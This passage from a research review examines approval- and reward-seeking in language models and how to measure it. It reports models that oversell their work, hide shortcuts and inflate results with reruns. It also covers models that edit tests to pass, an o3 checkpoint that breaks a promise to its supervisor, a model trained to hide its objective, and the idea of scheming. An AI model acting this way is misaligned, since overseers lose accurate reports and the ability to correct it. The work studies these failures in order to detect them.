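This seems to conflict with Shapira, Cheng and Orgad's finding that it made little difference whether the user or only an independent grader would see the reply. But they changed only the audience and kept the user's opinion in the prompt, whereas the forum experiment made the person being judged the one speaking to the model. Models may respond to a user arguing their own case, whoever reads the answer. A model that wanted the user's approval should also have answered differently depending on who would read the reply, at least on the factual questions that Shapira, Cheng and Orgad used.

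Even a model that clearly seeks the user's approval may not seek the evaluator's. If a model agrees with a user's wrong answer to a school mathematics problem, that is slight evidence against its seeking the approval of a grader that has the correct answer. Agreeing with the user earns the evaluator's approval when the user is the evaluator, as with the thumbs-up ratings that contributed to the withdrawn GPT-4o update, or when a paid rater shares the user's mistake.

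It is also doubtful that one motive explains all of these behaviours. *PARROT* describes Syco-bench, which has separate tests for behaviours including taking the user's side, mirroring the user's views and accepting delusions. Models' scores on these tests were only weakly correlated, at less than 0.3. In the table above, training made models less likely to give up correct answers but more likely to side with users' opinions. A change in a single, uniform tendency to please would have moved both in the same direction. However, a skilled approval-seeker's behaviour might also vary by situation. It could learn that people want correct sums and sympathetic advice, and it would then look much like a model with several unrelated habits.

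### Work that looks better than it is

Sycophancy is easy to look for because the user has said what they believe. When a model works alone for several hours, its final report may be all that anyone reads, and the model can win approval by making the report look good. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt named this behaviour apparent-success-seeking in spring 2026. His account draws mostly on his own work with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6.

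Greenblatt found that the models oversold their results, played down problems and stopped early while claiming to have finished. One model that had to replace a program's old functions with new ones left all the old ones in place and presented this as an "additive approach" that kept the program compatible with earlier code. Greenblatt had not seen Anthropic's models tell a direct and obviously deliberate lie, but he would consider a human colleague who behaved as they did pathologically dishonest.

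The models also took shortcuts that they didn't disclose. Greenblatt saw this most often on very hard tasks with no clean automatic check, especially when the shortcut was close to something the model was supposed to do. For example, someone writing an attack on a computer system may reasonably simulate some parts while working on others, but the models sometimes presented a mostly simulated attack as a complete success. On some kinds of task, Greenblatt saw cheating well over half the time.

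Greenblatt found that having a second copy of the model review the work helped. But reviewers often missed cheating unless he told them what kind to look for, and even then some accepted a misleading write-up. Runs with cheating tended to accomplish less but look better, so a reviewer's score could be a poor measure of real progress. Using such scores as a training reward would reinforce the cheating. Greenblatt suspects that something like this has already happened, and that the main cause is poor grading of hard-to-check tasks during reinforcement learning.

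Hard-to-check tasks should be the worst affected, because a grader that can't tell finished work from work that only looks finished will reward both equally. Work that only looks finished usually takes less effort, so a model under pressure to complete a task will tend to drift towards producing it. On easy-to-check tasks, the grader catches the difference and training corrects the behaviour.

But hard-to-check tasks are often harder in other ways, and models have had less good feedback on them, so honest incompetence would also be concentrated there. The difference is that an incompetent model believes its own report, while a model seeking apparent success leaves out information it has. Greenblatt found that models were mostly honest when he asked them directly what they had done, which suggests that they often had the information. But he found it hard to tell whether they believed the excuses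 they sometimes made for stopping early, and he could not always tell whether a failure came from bad motives or lack of ability.

Greenblatt thinks this behavior is more likely to come from a mix of drives and heuristics that did well in training, helped along by motivated reasoning, than from a coherent goal of appearing successful that the model deliberately pursues. One reader objected that everything Greenblatt describes would also follow if the models were trying as hard as they could to do what training would reward. An AI company employee argued instead that current models don't reason about their training in order to get high reward, and that they generally admit their mistakes when asked. Greenblatt agreed about the admissions but was less sure about the first claim, because he thought some OpenAI models had made fairly serious attempts to work out what their graders wanted.

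The account is limited because it is mostly one person's experience, and Greenblatt did not count how often each problem occurred across a representative set of tasks. He says his use of the models is unusual, since he gives them long, difficult projects with little supervision. He expects people who work closely with a model on ordinary programming to see less of this. Anthropic had described Claude Mythos Preview, a newer model, as its best-aligned release on essentially every dimension it could measure. Greenblatt was sceptical that this would hold for work like his, where the problem is greatest on the things hardest to measure.

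Other users have reported similar problems. Matthew Schwartz, a physicist at Harvard, used Claude to help write a paper and found that it had adjusted parameters to make plots match instead of looking for the errors. It also dropped part of an uncertainty estimate as too large, then smoothed the curve. The programmer Armin Ronacher let GPT-6 Astra run for 35 hours, using about 4 billion tokens, and got nothing of value. Ronacher suspects that training rewards the model for finishing long tasks and barely penalizes bad code. These reports show that the problem extends beyond Greenblatt's projects, but not how common it is, because people with bad experiences are more likely to write about them.

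Greenblatt also forecast about a 70% chance that the behaviour will be greatly reduced by spring 2027, and about a 45% chance that it will be almost completely gone. Both forecasts assume that the tasks get harder as the models improve. He expects companies to fix the versions that customers notice, but he thinks similar behaviour will very likely persist in work where experts disagree and no program can check the answer.

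### Checking the models' reports

Epoch AI, an organisation that studies AI progress, has since caught newer models overselling their work under more controlled conditions. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe an experiment in which Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips to invent a new way of training language models. The researchers compared the results with a method from a recent paper that neither model had seen. Sol's method achieved 15% of the paper's improvement after the researchers corrected for its slower training, and Fable 5's achieved none.

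Both models reported better results than these. When they failed to make progress, they repeated almost identical training runs, which can make a useless method look good by chance. If the scores of identical runs vary with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of ten will be about 1.5 points above the average, even if the method hasn't improved. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned the reruns in passing and only for some of the measurements, and Sol's write-up left them out.

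The transcripts show that both models recognised that the reruns would inflate their scores, so ignorance is not a good explanation. Owen and Bye still consider it unclear how far this was intentional cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour. The write-ups also described the methods in great detail but barely mentioned the existing work those methods were based on. Little in the write-ups was directly untrue, which matches Greenblatt's description of models that mislead people without clearly lying.

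A later model, GPT-6 Astra, left out something more basic, that it got the highest score by partly rebuilding the paper's method. It had probably seen the paper in its training data, and it searched the code it had been given for the method's name, but its report never mentioned the method. Anyone who read only the report would have credited Astra with an original idea.

The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a simpler case from a benchmark of real freelance projects. GPT-5.5 had to produce a 3D model of a bathroom and a picture of it. The picture looked good, but GPT-5.5 had made it with an image generator, and the 3D model was untextured and badly shaped. Anyone who judged the work by the picture would have approved it. Opening the 3D file was enough to reveal the problem, like adding a second camera in the robot hand example.

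Models can also be selective about which judgements they report. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes an experiment in which two AI agents carried out research projects and used AI tools to review their own drafts. The reviews raised many of the problems that human experts later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. According to R&D World, the agents gave too much weight to the most lenient review tool, which recommended accepting early drafts, and cited it in their final reports. An approval-seeker would do this, but so would an overconfident researcher who thought the stricter reviewers were wrong.

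Epoch has also tested models on its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research. Staff marked the results against the standards they apply to each other. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports the October round, in which the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. They did better on clearly defined tasks, such as data analysis, than on those that call for judgement. For a pilot experiment, Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

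*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 82% by November, while GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. None of the six models met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task, although two Claude models were as good as a contractor at analysing a data centre. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmarks but were 17 points apart when people marked their work by hand, so similar benchmark scores can hide a large difference in the quality of real work.

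Epoch's study is stronger evidence than Greenblatt's account about the quality of the work, because it used several models, fixed tasks and written criteria. It is weaker evidence about overselling, because a low mark doesn't show whether the model knew its work was poor. Astra may have mistaken its own error for a discovery. Hong also found that models preferred their own output to better work by people, and a model with that bias could sincerely praise its own bad report.

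Testers could distinguish sincere overconfidence from overselling by showing the model its own work in a new conversation, without saying who produced it, and asking it to list faults. If the model lists faults that it left out of its original report, it was able to recognise them. If it finds none, it may believe what it reported, and training it to be more candid would do little good until its judgement improved.

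## Changing what a model believes its evaluator rewards

The tests so far need a mistake that the evaluator really makes, and such mistakes are hard to find. A tester can instead change what the model believes its evaluator likes. An approval-seeking model acts on that belief, so changing it can make almost any task distinguish an approval-seeker from a model with the intended goal. For example, a Python program runs the same way whether its text is in single or double quotation marks. Suppose a model comes to believe that its grader prefers single quotes and its developer prefers double ones. An approval-seeker will then use single quotes, and a model that follows its developer will use double ones. The tester needs to know what the model has been taught, but doesn't need to know more about programming than the grader does.

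In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, used this idea to measure reward-seeking, which is approval-seeking aimed at an automated grader. Their measure is how much a model's behaviour changes when its beliefs about the grader change. Reward-seeking here includes valuing reward for itself and valuing it as a means to something else. The result applies only to the kind of task they test, since a model might think about graders when programming but never in casual conversation.

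### Why not just tell the model?

The easiest way to change a model's beliefs is to put the new information in the prompt, and this sometimes works. Højmark and colleagues asked a version of OpenAI's o3 for an odd number in a prompt that also contained a stray block of data describing a grader that rewards even numbers, and the model answered 4.

Other models realised that they were being tested. One sided with the users because it reasoned that graders would reward this, so its answer looked like loyalty to users even though it was seeking the graders' approval. Another called the grader's stated preference a trap and sided with OpenAI's leadership. GPT-5.5 also treated the conflict as a test and wrote its code in the style that users wanted. These examples show that a good result can't be trusted, because a reward-seeker that recognises a test for reward-seeking will try to pass it. The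 researchers picked the examples by hand, so they don't show how common the problem is.

As with other statements in a prompt, a model may also simply disbelieve that OpenAI's leadership has strict views on quotation marks.

Reading a model's written reasoning avoids these problems but misses too much. On tasks designed to bring out reward-seeking, two versions of o3 wrote about graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%. So in at least some cases, they acted to satisfy the grader without mentioning it.

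### Training in a false belief

Højmark and colleagues therefore used synthetic document finetuning, which trains a model further on invented documents written as though some claim were true. The model learns to predict the next token of each document, as in pretraining, and learns the claim much as it learned that Paris is the capital of France.

The researchers first describe a fictional world in which, for example, OpenAI's leadership insists on double quotes. A language model breaks this description into separate facts and expands them into about 4,600 documents, including news articles, internal memos and academic papers, totaling about 10 million tokens. One document is a transcript of a staff meeting in which OpenAI's chief executive treats double quotes as a matter of core values. In another, the European aviation safety agency requires a particular kind of loop in aircraft software.

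The documents describe only what somebody rewards or prefers, not how AI models behave. If they described AI models as using double quotes, the trained model might imitate those models, and its behaviour would not show whom it was trying to please.

In early experiments, models could answer questions about a new belief but often didn't use it while programming. The researchers then dropped two parts of the standard recipe that discourage a model from bringing up the new facts unprompted: a tag at the start of each document and a share of ordinary text mixed in with the invented documents. Earlier work had found that dropping these parts makes it slightly easier for the model to recognise the belief as artificial. The researchers searched the models' reasoning for suspicions that the belief was artificial and found no clear cases, although a model could have doubts without writing them down.

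### Two authorities and two copies

Changing a single belief is not enough to tell whether a model seeks its evaluator's approval. Højmark and colleagues deliberately trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents about a fictional EU regulation that favoured list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in Python. The model began to use list comprehensions, and wrote in its reasoning that leadership would want its code to comply with EU law. In these first experiments, models changed their behaviour by about the same amount whichever authority the documents described.

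The same thing could happen with graders. A model whose goal is to help users might learn that graders reward list comprehensions, conclude that users probably like them too, and use them for the users' sake. Højmark and colleagues add that reading thousands of documents about list comprehensions might just make the model more likely to think of them.

To rule out both explanations, the researchers train two copies of the model. The first learns that the grader prefers list comprehensions and the developer prefers ordinary loops, and the second learns the reverse. Neither copy can assume that the developer wants whatever the grader wants, because its documents contradict this. Both are also trained on the same amount of text about each style and each authority, so familiarity should affect them equally.

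Let R(G_f, D_¬f) be the share of outputs with feature f, such as list comprehensions, from the copy that believes the grader G prefers f and the developer D prefers the alternative. The measure is

Δ = logit R(G_f, D_¬f) − logit R(G_¬f, D_f)

where logit p = ln(p / (1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds. Suppose the first copy uses list comprehensions 80% of the time and the second 50%. The odds are 4 to 1 and 1 to 1, so the gap is ln 4, or about 1.4. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader, and a negative one that it sides with the developer. A gap near zero could mean that the two pull equally hard or that the model ignores both.

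A difference in percentages would understate some changes. If a model already uses a style 95% of the time, its rate can rise by only 5 points. On the logarithmic scale, going from 95% to 99% is a slightly larger change than going from 50% to 80%. The researchers also add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each count, because a rate of exactly 0% or 100% would make the logarithm infinite.

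The three style choices were whether to use list comprehensions, which quotation marks to use, and whether a program handles errors gracefully or stops at once. The four authorities were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law. EU law served as a control, since there is no particular reason for it to affect how a model writes code.

### A check on models with known goals

Højmark and colleagues built three model organisms (models deliberately trained to have a known flaw) to test whether the gap shows whom a model is trying to please. They told gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to serve one authority in situations where users, graders and leadership wanted different things. They kept the runs in which it did so, rewrote its reasoning so that the wish to please appeared to be its own, and trained the model on the edited runs.

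On short Python problems, the method identified the right authority for all three model organisms. For example, when the grader and users disagreed about list comprehensions, the two copies of the grader-pleasing model used them at rates that differed by 81 percentage points in the grader's favour. The grader-pleasing and leadership-pleasing models also gave the expected results on three harder sets of tasks, but the user-pleasing model appeared to favour the grader slightly over users on all three.

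The researchers attribute this result to the user-pleasing organism rather than to their measurement. The original gpt-oss-120b already leaned towards the grader, so the training had to overcome that tendency and was less successful than it was for the other two organisms. When the researchers asked the organisms directly whom they served, the user-pleasing model named users 82% of the time, while the other two named their own authorities 99% and 94% of the time. The training did move the gap towards users on all four sets of tasks.

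This explanation is plausible, but one could give it whenever the test and the training disagreed. The result also suggests that the method is better at comparing two versions of a model than at judging one alone. Someone who tested only the user-pleasing model, and not the original, would have concluded from three of the four sets of tasks that it favoured graders.

With the organisms, even checking whether a model had learned the new beliefs was difficult. After one round of training, the leadership-pleasing model correctly stated EU law's preferred style only 27% of the time. It had learned the preference, since it answered correctly every time when the researchers trained it on the EU documents alone. In 18% of the 312 answers they examined more closely, the model recalled both preferences but gave leadership's preferred style. A tester who asks a model to predict its evaluator's mistakes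 could have the same problem, since the model's goal may influence that answer too.

### o3 early and late in its training

Højmark and colleagues then applied the method to four checkpoints of o3, which are versions saved at different points in training. The checkpoints come from a reinforcement learning run aimed at capabilities, without safety training, so they are not the o3 that OpenAI released. The researchers trained 36 separate copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three styles, six pairs of authorities and two opposite sets of beliefs.

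Averaged over 14 programming tests, the late checkpoint sided with the grader more than the early one did, whether the grader conflicted with users, leadership or EU law. Comparisons without the grader changed much less, so the model had not just become more responsive to authority. The rise was uneven, however. On a test that combined programming with a moral dilemma, the researchers estimated only a 17% probability that the gap between grader and users had grown.

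Using the wrong quotation marks harms nobody, so the researchers also tested honesty. One copy of each checkpoint learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The model was then given a programming task that required a restricted tool. To get the access it needed, it had to promise a supervisor that it would never use the tool. The table shows how often it made the promise and broke it, with about 300 runs per figure.

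| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants finishing |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Changing the belief multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 for the early checkpoint and by about 68 for the late one. In one run, the late checkpoint wrote in its reasoning that leadership treats a broken commitment as a failure and that an honest answer would fail the grader's tests. It decided to make the promise and break it, which it called "explicit deception: a broken promise with the supervisor."

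Learning that the grader rewards finishing didn't make the late checkpoint more deceptive, since it had broken the promise about as often before it read any documents. Learning that the grader rewards honesty made it far more honest, but presumably only for as long as it held that belief. With either belief, the early checkpoint broke fewer promises than it had before reading the documents, perhaps because reading so much about honesty made it more honest in general.

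The invented documents described situations much like the test, in which an agent either secretly gets round an obstacle or admits failure. This may have made the beliefs unusually easy to apply. But the belief about the grader also made little difference to the early checkpoint and a large difference to the late one on a second task, in which the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator.

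### Could something else explain the rise?

The late checkpoint might just be better at remembering what it read. All four checkpoints did about equally well on direct questions about the documents, but later checkpoints brought up the new preferences more often while programming. On ten of the tests, among the runs with the longest reasoning, the late checkpoint mentioned these preferences about 11% of the time and the early one about 1%.

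Højmark and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison using only runs in which the model recalled the preferences correctly. The gap in the grader's favour still grew. This is the right control, but it kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's runs on those ten tests, so the result rests on little data.

Training might also make a model find documents about fussy graders more believable than documents about a fussy chief executive. The researchers asked the early and late checkpoints to rate how realistic the documents seemed. The late checkpoint's ratings were slightly lower, but by a similar amount for every authority. The researchers consider this weak evidence, because a model's ratings may not reflect how deeply training changed its beliefs.

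A third possibility is that a model that is better at programming associates code more strongly with graders than with users or executives, without caring more about reward. The researchers suggest testing this with cases where the grader conflicts with Python's official style guide, but had not done so. The honesty results count somewhat against this explanation, because they concern a broken promise rather than a style of code.

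Chance is unlikely to explain the difference between 87% and 9%. When the researchers repeated one training set-up five times on a smaller model, the results differed by at most 6 points. The five sets of documents overlapped heavily, so the true variation is probably larger, but it would have to be many times larger to explain the difference. It is less clear whether other models would show the same trend, because all of this evidence comes from a single training run.

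The method is also better at finding reward-seeking than at ruling it out. The researchers adjusted the documents and the training recipe many times before getting reliable results, so if a new model showed no gap, they could not tell whether it was indifferent to its grader or the documents had failed. They also worry that more capable models may notice that someone has altered their beliefs and hide their real preferences, which would bring back the problem the documents were meant to solve.

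### Models that learned to cheat

If the gap measures reward-seeking, it should be larger in models that have learned to exploit their graders. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had produced two such models by rewarding gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 whenever their code passed a set of tests. Both learned to edit the tests. Højmark and colleagues had no part in training these models, so testing them is a fairer check than testing the organisms they built themselves.

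On short Python problems, using list comprehensions as the feature, the average shift towards the grader's preference was:

| Model | Original | After learning to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

The difference between the two models matches Redwood's separate impression that gpt-oss-120b had absorbed the training more strongly. The comparison isn't entirely even, because the documents were about OpenAI's grader and leadership, and Kimi K2.5 comes from a different company.

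The documents never mentioned editing tests. If a model had learned only to edit tests, that wouldn't explain why it builds lists differently when its beliefs about the grader change. Cheating on tests seems to have made these models more attentive to graders in general. The researchers suggest that developers could measure the gap during training as an early warning that a grader is rewarding something it shouldn't.

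Training on the documents may itself have changed the model's cheating. After it, the gpt-oss-120b cheater edited the test file in only 2% of runs, no more often than the original model. It still found ways to pass an impossible test in 39% of runs, compared with 16% for the original, so some of its tendency to cheat evidently survived. But testers who use this method always measure a slightly different model from the one they want to know about.

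### A model trained to please reward models

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues used invented documents to build an approval-seeking model, then asked other researchers to find out what was wrong with it. The documents described 52 made-up errors in reward models, such as giving high scores to recipes that contain chocolate, however unsuitable, and low scores to health advice that recommends seeing a doctor. The documents also made it clear that users don't judge responses this way.

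The researchers trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on about 520,000 such documents, then rewarded it for exploiting 47 of the errors. They held back the other five, including a supposed preference for poems followed by an extra rhyme about the task. The table shows how often the model exploited an error when it could.

| Stage | 47 rewarded errors | 5 held-back errors |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 23% | 17% |
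| After reading the documents | 21% | 20% |
| After training to exploit the 47 | 37% | 45% |

The starting rates are above zero because some recipes contain chocolate anyway. Knowing about the errors made little difference on its own, but once the model had learned to exploit some of them, it exploited the others too. When Marks and colleagues left out the documents and kept the rest of the training, the effect was much weaker, so the model was evidently using what it had read about reward models.

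They also used prompts to test the model on new reward-model errors. They put a news article about a newly discovered preference of reward models, such as one for blocks of code, among several unrelated articles, and then asked about one of the others. The trained model adopted the new preference more often when the article attributed it to reward models than when it attributed it to another group, such as mathematicians. The attribution made almost no difference to the original model. Information in a prompt can therefore reveal approval-seeking when the model doesn't recognise the test, although this model was older and less capable than those that recognised the prompts of Højmark and colleagues as tests.

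Four teams then investigated the model without knowing how it had been trained. The model's makers had also trained it to keep its objective secret. To succeed, a team had to trace the odd rhymes to the reward models' 52 supposed errors and identify more than 90% of them.

| Team | Access | Outcome | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model weights and training data | Succeeded | 1.5 |
| 2 | Model weights and training data | Succeeded | 31 |
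| 3 | Training data and conversations with the model | Succeeded | 10 |
| 4 | Conversations with the model only | Failed | More than 70 |

The hours for the successful teams measure the time until they found the invented documents, after which the remaining work was easy. Teams 1 and 2 found them with the help of tools that identify recognisable concepts in a model's internal activity. Team 3 wrote the opening words of the model's replies, which led the model to produce phrases such as "reward model". The team planned to search the data for these phrases, but before doing so, it found the documents by searching for a fictional person's name.

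The game was easier than a real investigation in one important way, because the training data contained a complete written list of what the model was trying to exploit. A model that became approval-seeking through ordinary training would come with no such list. The game was also harder in another way, because developers don't normally train their models to hide their goals. The fourth team could in principle have run the news-article test, which requires only conversations, but it would first have had to suspect that reward models were involved. Marks and colleagues think this team had too many possible explanations to search through.

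### Invented preferences and real mistakes

The experiments with changed beliefs measure how strongly a model responds to automated graders with made-up tastes. Exploiting people's real mistakes also requires knowing what people get wrong and, often, writing something persuasive enough to fool them. Choosing a style of quotation mark requires neither, and it doesn't conflict with any other goal the model might have. The broken promises are closer to the real problem, because the model gave up honesty to please the grader. But thousands of documents had spelled out the grader's preference, so the model didn't have to work it out by watching people make mistakes.

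A model that learned to program from automated tests and to converse from human ratings might also care about graders and not about people. The opposite failure is possible too, where a model shows no gap but still misleads people. The small models that Wen and colleagues trained became better at getting wrong answers past human evaluators, but they may have had no beliefs about evaluators to change.

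A tester could combine the two approaches. One copy of a model would read documents in which typical raters grade its factual answers, and another would read documents in which experts grade them. Both copies would then answer questions that typical raters are known to get wrong. Like the prompts in the five-step test, the documents would name the evaluators without listing their mistakes. The tester would still need an answer key and a set of real mistakes, but would not need to tell the model in the prompt who is judging it.

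### Telling a model how good its evaluator is

Harris and colleagues use a model's beliefs about its evaluator to improve training that relies on flawed feedback. During training, they add a label to each prompt describing the evaluator. When the model is in use, they give it a label describing a better evaluator than any used in training.

In their main test of sycophancy, a small model checks a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem. The user is wrong about half the time. The model earns 1 point for rejecting a wrong answer and s points for agreeing with it, where s varies between 0.5 and 1.5 depending on how suggestible the evaluator is. The average of s is 1, so a model that doesn't know s can expect the same reward either way. A model that sees a label giving the evaluator's suggestibility can earn more by rejecting wrong answers when s is below 1 and agreeing with them when s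 is above 1.

After training, the researchers set the label to 0% suggestibility, though the lowest level used in training was 33%. The model wrongly agreed with the user in 21.6% of cases on average, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without labels and 47.6% for one trained with randomly assigned labels. These figures appear to be shares of all problems, since each one and the matching accuracy add up to nearly 100%. If so, the model trained without labels accepted almost every wrong answer. The 21.6% is an average over nine runs. In six of them the model learned to follow the label, and in the other three it stayed about as sycophantic as it had been before training.

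A second experiment used political writing. The researchers trained a model on responses labelled as having a progressive or conservative slant, then asked it for unbiased ones. Its responses were even-handed 64.8% of the time, compared with 49.8% when it was trained without the labels. The model had scored 82.0% before this training, so the labels prevented less than half of the drop.

As the sums show, the training rewards the model for being honest with strict evaluators and agreeable with lenient ones, and the model did falsely agree more often as the label described a more suggestible evaluator. By the standard of Højmark and colleagues, a model like this is strongly reward-seeking. A label describing an evaluator who wants true answers gets the model to give them, but doesn't give it the goal of telling the truth.

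This method depends on the model believing the label. Harris and colleagues acknowledge that the model might treat the label as a clue to which of its real evaluators is marking the answer, and disregard a description that fits none of them. They expect it to take the label at least partly at face value, but they are unsure. For one-digit sums, the model can easily believe in an evaluator who can't be fooled. But for a question that no person or program can check, the label would have to describe an evaluator that the model has good reason to think doesn't exist.

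## Telling approval-seeking from habits and from scheming

Suppose a model gives a wrong answer that its evaluator prefers, and a tester has ruled out both ignorance of the right answer and too much trust in what people say. Several explanations remain. The model may be seeking approval. It may have a habit that training rewarded, such as agreeing with anyone who sounds confident. It may be scheming, seeking good marks so that it can gain power later. Or it may have the intended goal but be wrong about what its developers want.

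A model may only be mistaken about what its developers want, which is easy to overlook. If a coding model loses reward for refusing to hard-code the answer that a faulty test expects, training could make it care about passing tests, or could teach it that its developers like hard-coded answers. A tester can convince the model that they don't and see whether it stops hard-coding. A model that was only mistaken should stop, while an approval-seeker should continue as long as it expects the same faulty test to set its reward.

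### What training selects for

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research (2025) propose the behavioural selection model as a way to compare these explanations. They treat a neural network as a collection of patterns, each of which influences its behaviour in certain situations. Training strengthens the patterns that lead to rewarded behaviour. To predict which patterns will drive the trained model's behaviour, they ask how much the behaviour each pattern causes during training helps to preserve that pattern.

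A coding model's reward might combine the results of tests on its code with a score from a reward model. Higher reward would give the patterns behind the code more influence over the model that the company deploys. That influence could then lead to other things, such as money or power.

Approval-seekers aim at the reward or something very close to it. Schemers aim at something that comes after deployment, and they need the reward to get it. A model with a bundle of narrow habits aims at things that come before the reward. One habit might lead it to pass correct tests, another to pass faulty ones, and another to write explanations that appeal to the reward model. Approval-seekers, schemers and models with a well-balanced bundle of habits can all earn the highest possible reward. A model with the intended goal usually can't, because it gives up points whenever a test is faulty.

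This doesn't rule out the intended goal. In the behavioural selection model, a motive is more likely to end up driving a model's behaviour if it leads to high reward, but its chances also depend on how likely it was to form. Many current models probably finish training without trying some of the cheats that would have increased their reward, so training can't have reinforced those cheats.

Since the other three earn equal reward, the choice among them depends on weaker considerations. Habits are quick to apply because the model doesn't have to work out what anyone wants, but each new kind of task needs a new habit. A model that can work out what an unfamiliar grader rewards will do well immediately, and training will then strengthen the general motive behind that behavior. But if a company uses only a few kinds of grader, a few habits might be enough.

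One argument for expecting scheming is that a huge number of long-term goals would lead a model to scheme, while only a few goals amount to wanting approval. This assumes that the chance of training producing a kind of goal is roughly proportional to the number of goals of that kind, which nobody has shown. An argument for expecting approval-seeking is that a schemer has to remember that it wants reward because reward serves its long-term goal. In training, the conclusion is always to get the reward, so the model never needs this reasoning and may lose it, and would then simply want reward.

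### Does reward become the goal?

The AI researcher Alex Turner argued in 2022 that reward shapes a model but doesn't usually become its goal. Turner imagines a person who trains an AI to clear up rubbish by pressing a button whenever it puts some in the bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to the action, which were about rubbish. Later, the AI works out that it could press the button itself. Turner sees no reason why it would, since this would train it to press the button instead of clearing up rubbish. Evolution similarly selected people for passing on their genes, but few people have that as their main goal.

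Turner defines a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. An evaluator's mistakes can reward a model that hasn't completed the task, or fail to reward one that has. Even then, training could be strengthening a habit that the mistake happens to reward, rather than a desire for reward.

Turner's argument also depends on what the model is thinking about when it earns reward. Pretraining exposes a language model to text about graders and reward before reinforcement learning begins, and Turner acknowledged in 2025 that the original argument had missed this. Such a model could think about reward from the start, and training on human feedback might reinforce those thoughts. *When is reward ever the optimization target* records a broader disagreement from the writer gwern, who argued that reward is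 the goal for a wide range of reinforcement learning algorithms.

A toy model from 2026 explores when thoughts about reward would spread. In each attempt at a task, an AI either reasons about how to get reward, with probability p, or relies on skills specific to that task. Its expected reward is

pS + (1 − p)L

where S is the average reward when it reasons about reward and L is the average when it doesn't. In the simplest case, the pressure to reason about reward more often is proportional to p(1 − p)(S − L).

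Suppose S is 0.8 and L is 0.5, but the AI reasons about reward only 1% of the time (p = 0.01). The pressure to reason about reward more often is about 0.003. The pressure to improve the task-specific skill is (1 − p)L(1 − L), or about 0.25, roughly 80 times stronger. If both are equally easy to learn, the skill will probably catch up before reasoning about reward becomes common, at which point that reasoning will no longer have an advantage.

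Training on 100 kinds of task could change the outcome. If reasoning about reward carries over from each task to all the others, but task-specific skills don't carry over at all, the pressures towards reasoning about reward add up to about 0.3, while each skill still gets only 0.25. In the toy model's simulations, reward-seeking took over once training covered enough kinds of task, and it needed more kinds when it was rarer at the start.

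Because leading models train on many kinds of task, the toy model is a reason to take approval-seeking seriously despite Turner's argument. But it assumes that reward-seeking starts with an advantage and carries over at least as well as other skills do. Its author had not yet tested it on real training and warns against taking the details too seriously.

### What each account predicts

The table below shows how a model would be expected to behave in four situations under each account. It assumes that the model knows the truth and can tell what each evaluator believes. "False" means the wrong answer that the usual evaluator prefers. A familiar mistake is one that training has already rewarded. Question marks indicate uncertain predictions.

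| | Familiar mistake | New kind of mistake | Better-informed evaluator known to be watching | No evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended goal | True | True | True | True |
| Approval-seeking | False | False | True | Either? |
| Habits | False | True? | False? | False? |
| Scheming | False | False? | True | Either? |

A model with the intended goal tells the truth in all four situations, because its answer doesn't depend on who is judging. This assumes it understands what its developers want. If training has taught it that they want the popular answer, it will look like a model with a habit until somebody corrects it.

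An approval-seeker gives the false answer whenever its evaluator prefers it, whether or not the mistake came up in training. If it knows a better-informed evaluator is watching, it gives the true answer, because that answer wins approval. Its behaviour without an evaluator is uncertain. In Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, Mallen describes two possibilities. One kind of reward-seeker always acts on the chance, however small, that it is still in training, so it would give the answer its usual evaluator likes. Another kind acts on its other motives once it believes training has ended, and those might be honest or not. Training somewhat favours the first kind, because the second stops pursuing reward whenever it wrongly believes training has ended. This selection pressure is weak if the model rarely makes that mistake.

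A habit produces the false answer in the situations where the model learned it. A new kind of mistake probably won't trigger it, so the model should answer truthfully, but this depends on how broad the habit is. A model that learned to repeat one popular myth will be truthful about others, while a model that learned to agree with confident people will go along with mistakes it has never seen. A better-informed evaluator shouldn't change a simple habit, but training could have taught the model to agree with ordinary users and be accurate with experts. With no evaluator, the habit should continue if its trigger is still there, such as a test for a model that hard-codes test answers or a user for a model that agrees with users.

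When evaluators make a familiar mistake, a schemer gives the false answer they reward, because good marks protect its position. It will probably do the same for a new mistake, but it might give up some marks if lying would make its developers suspicious. When it knows experts are watching, it tells the truth to avoid getting caught. Without an evaluator, its answer depends on its goals. Most factual questions don't affect a plan to gain power, so it might answer them truthfully. If a question does matter to the plan, it might deceive people, or tell the truth because it suspects a test.

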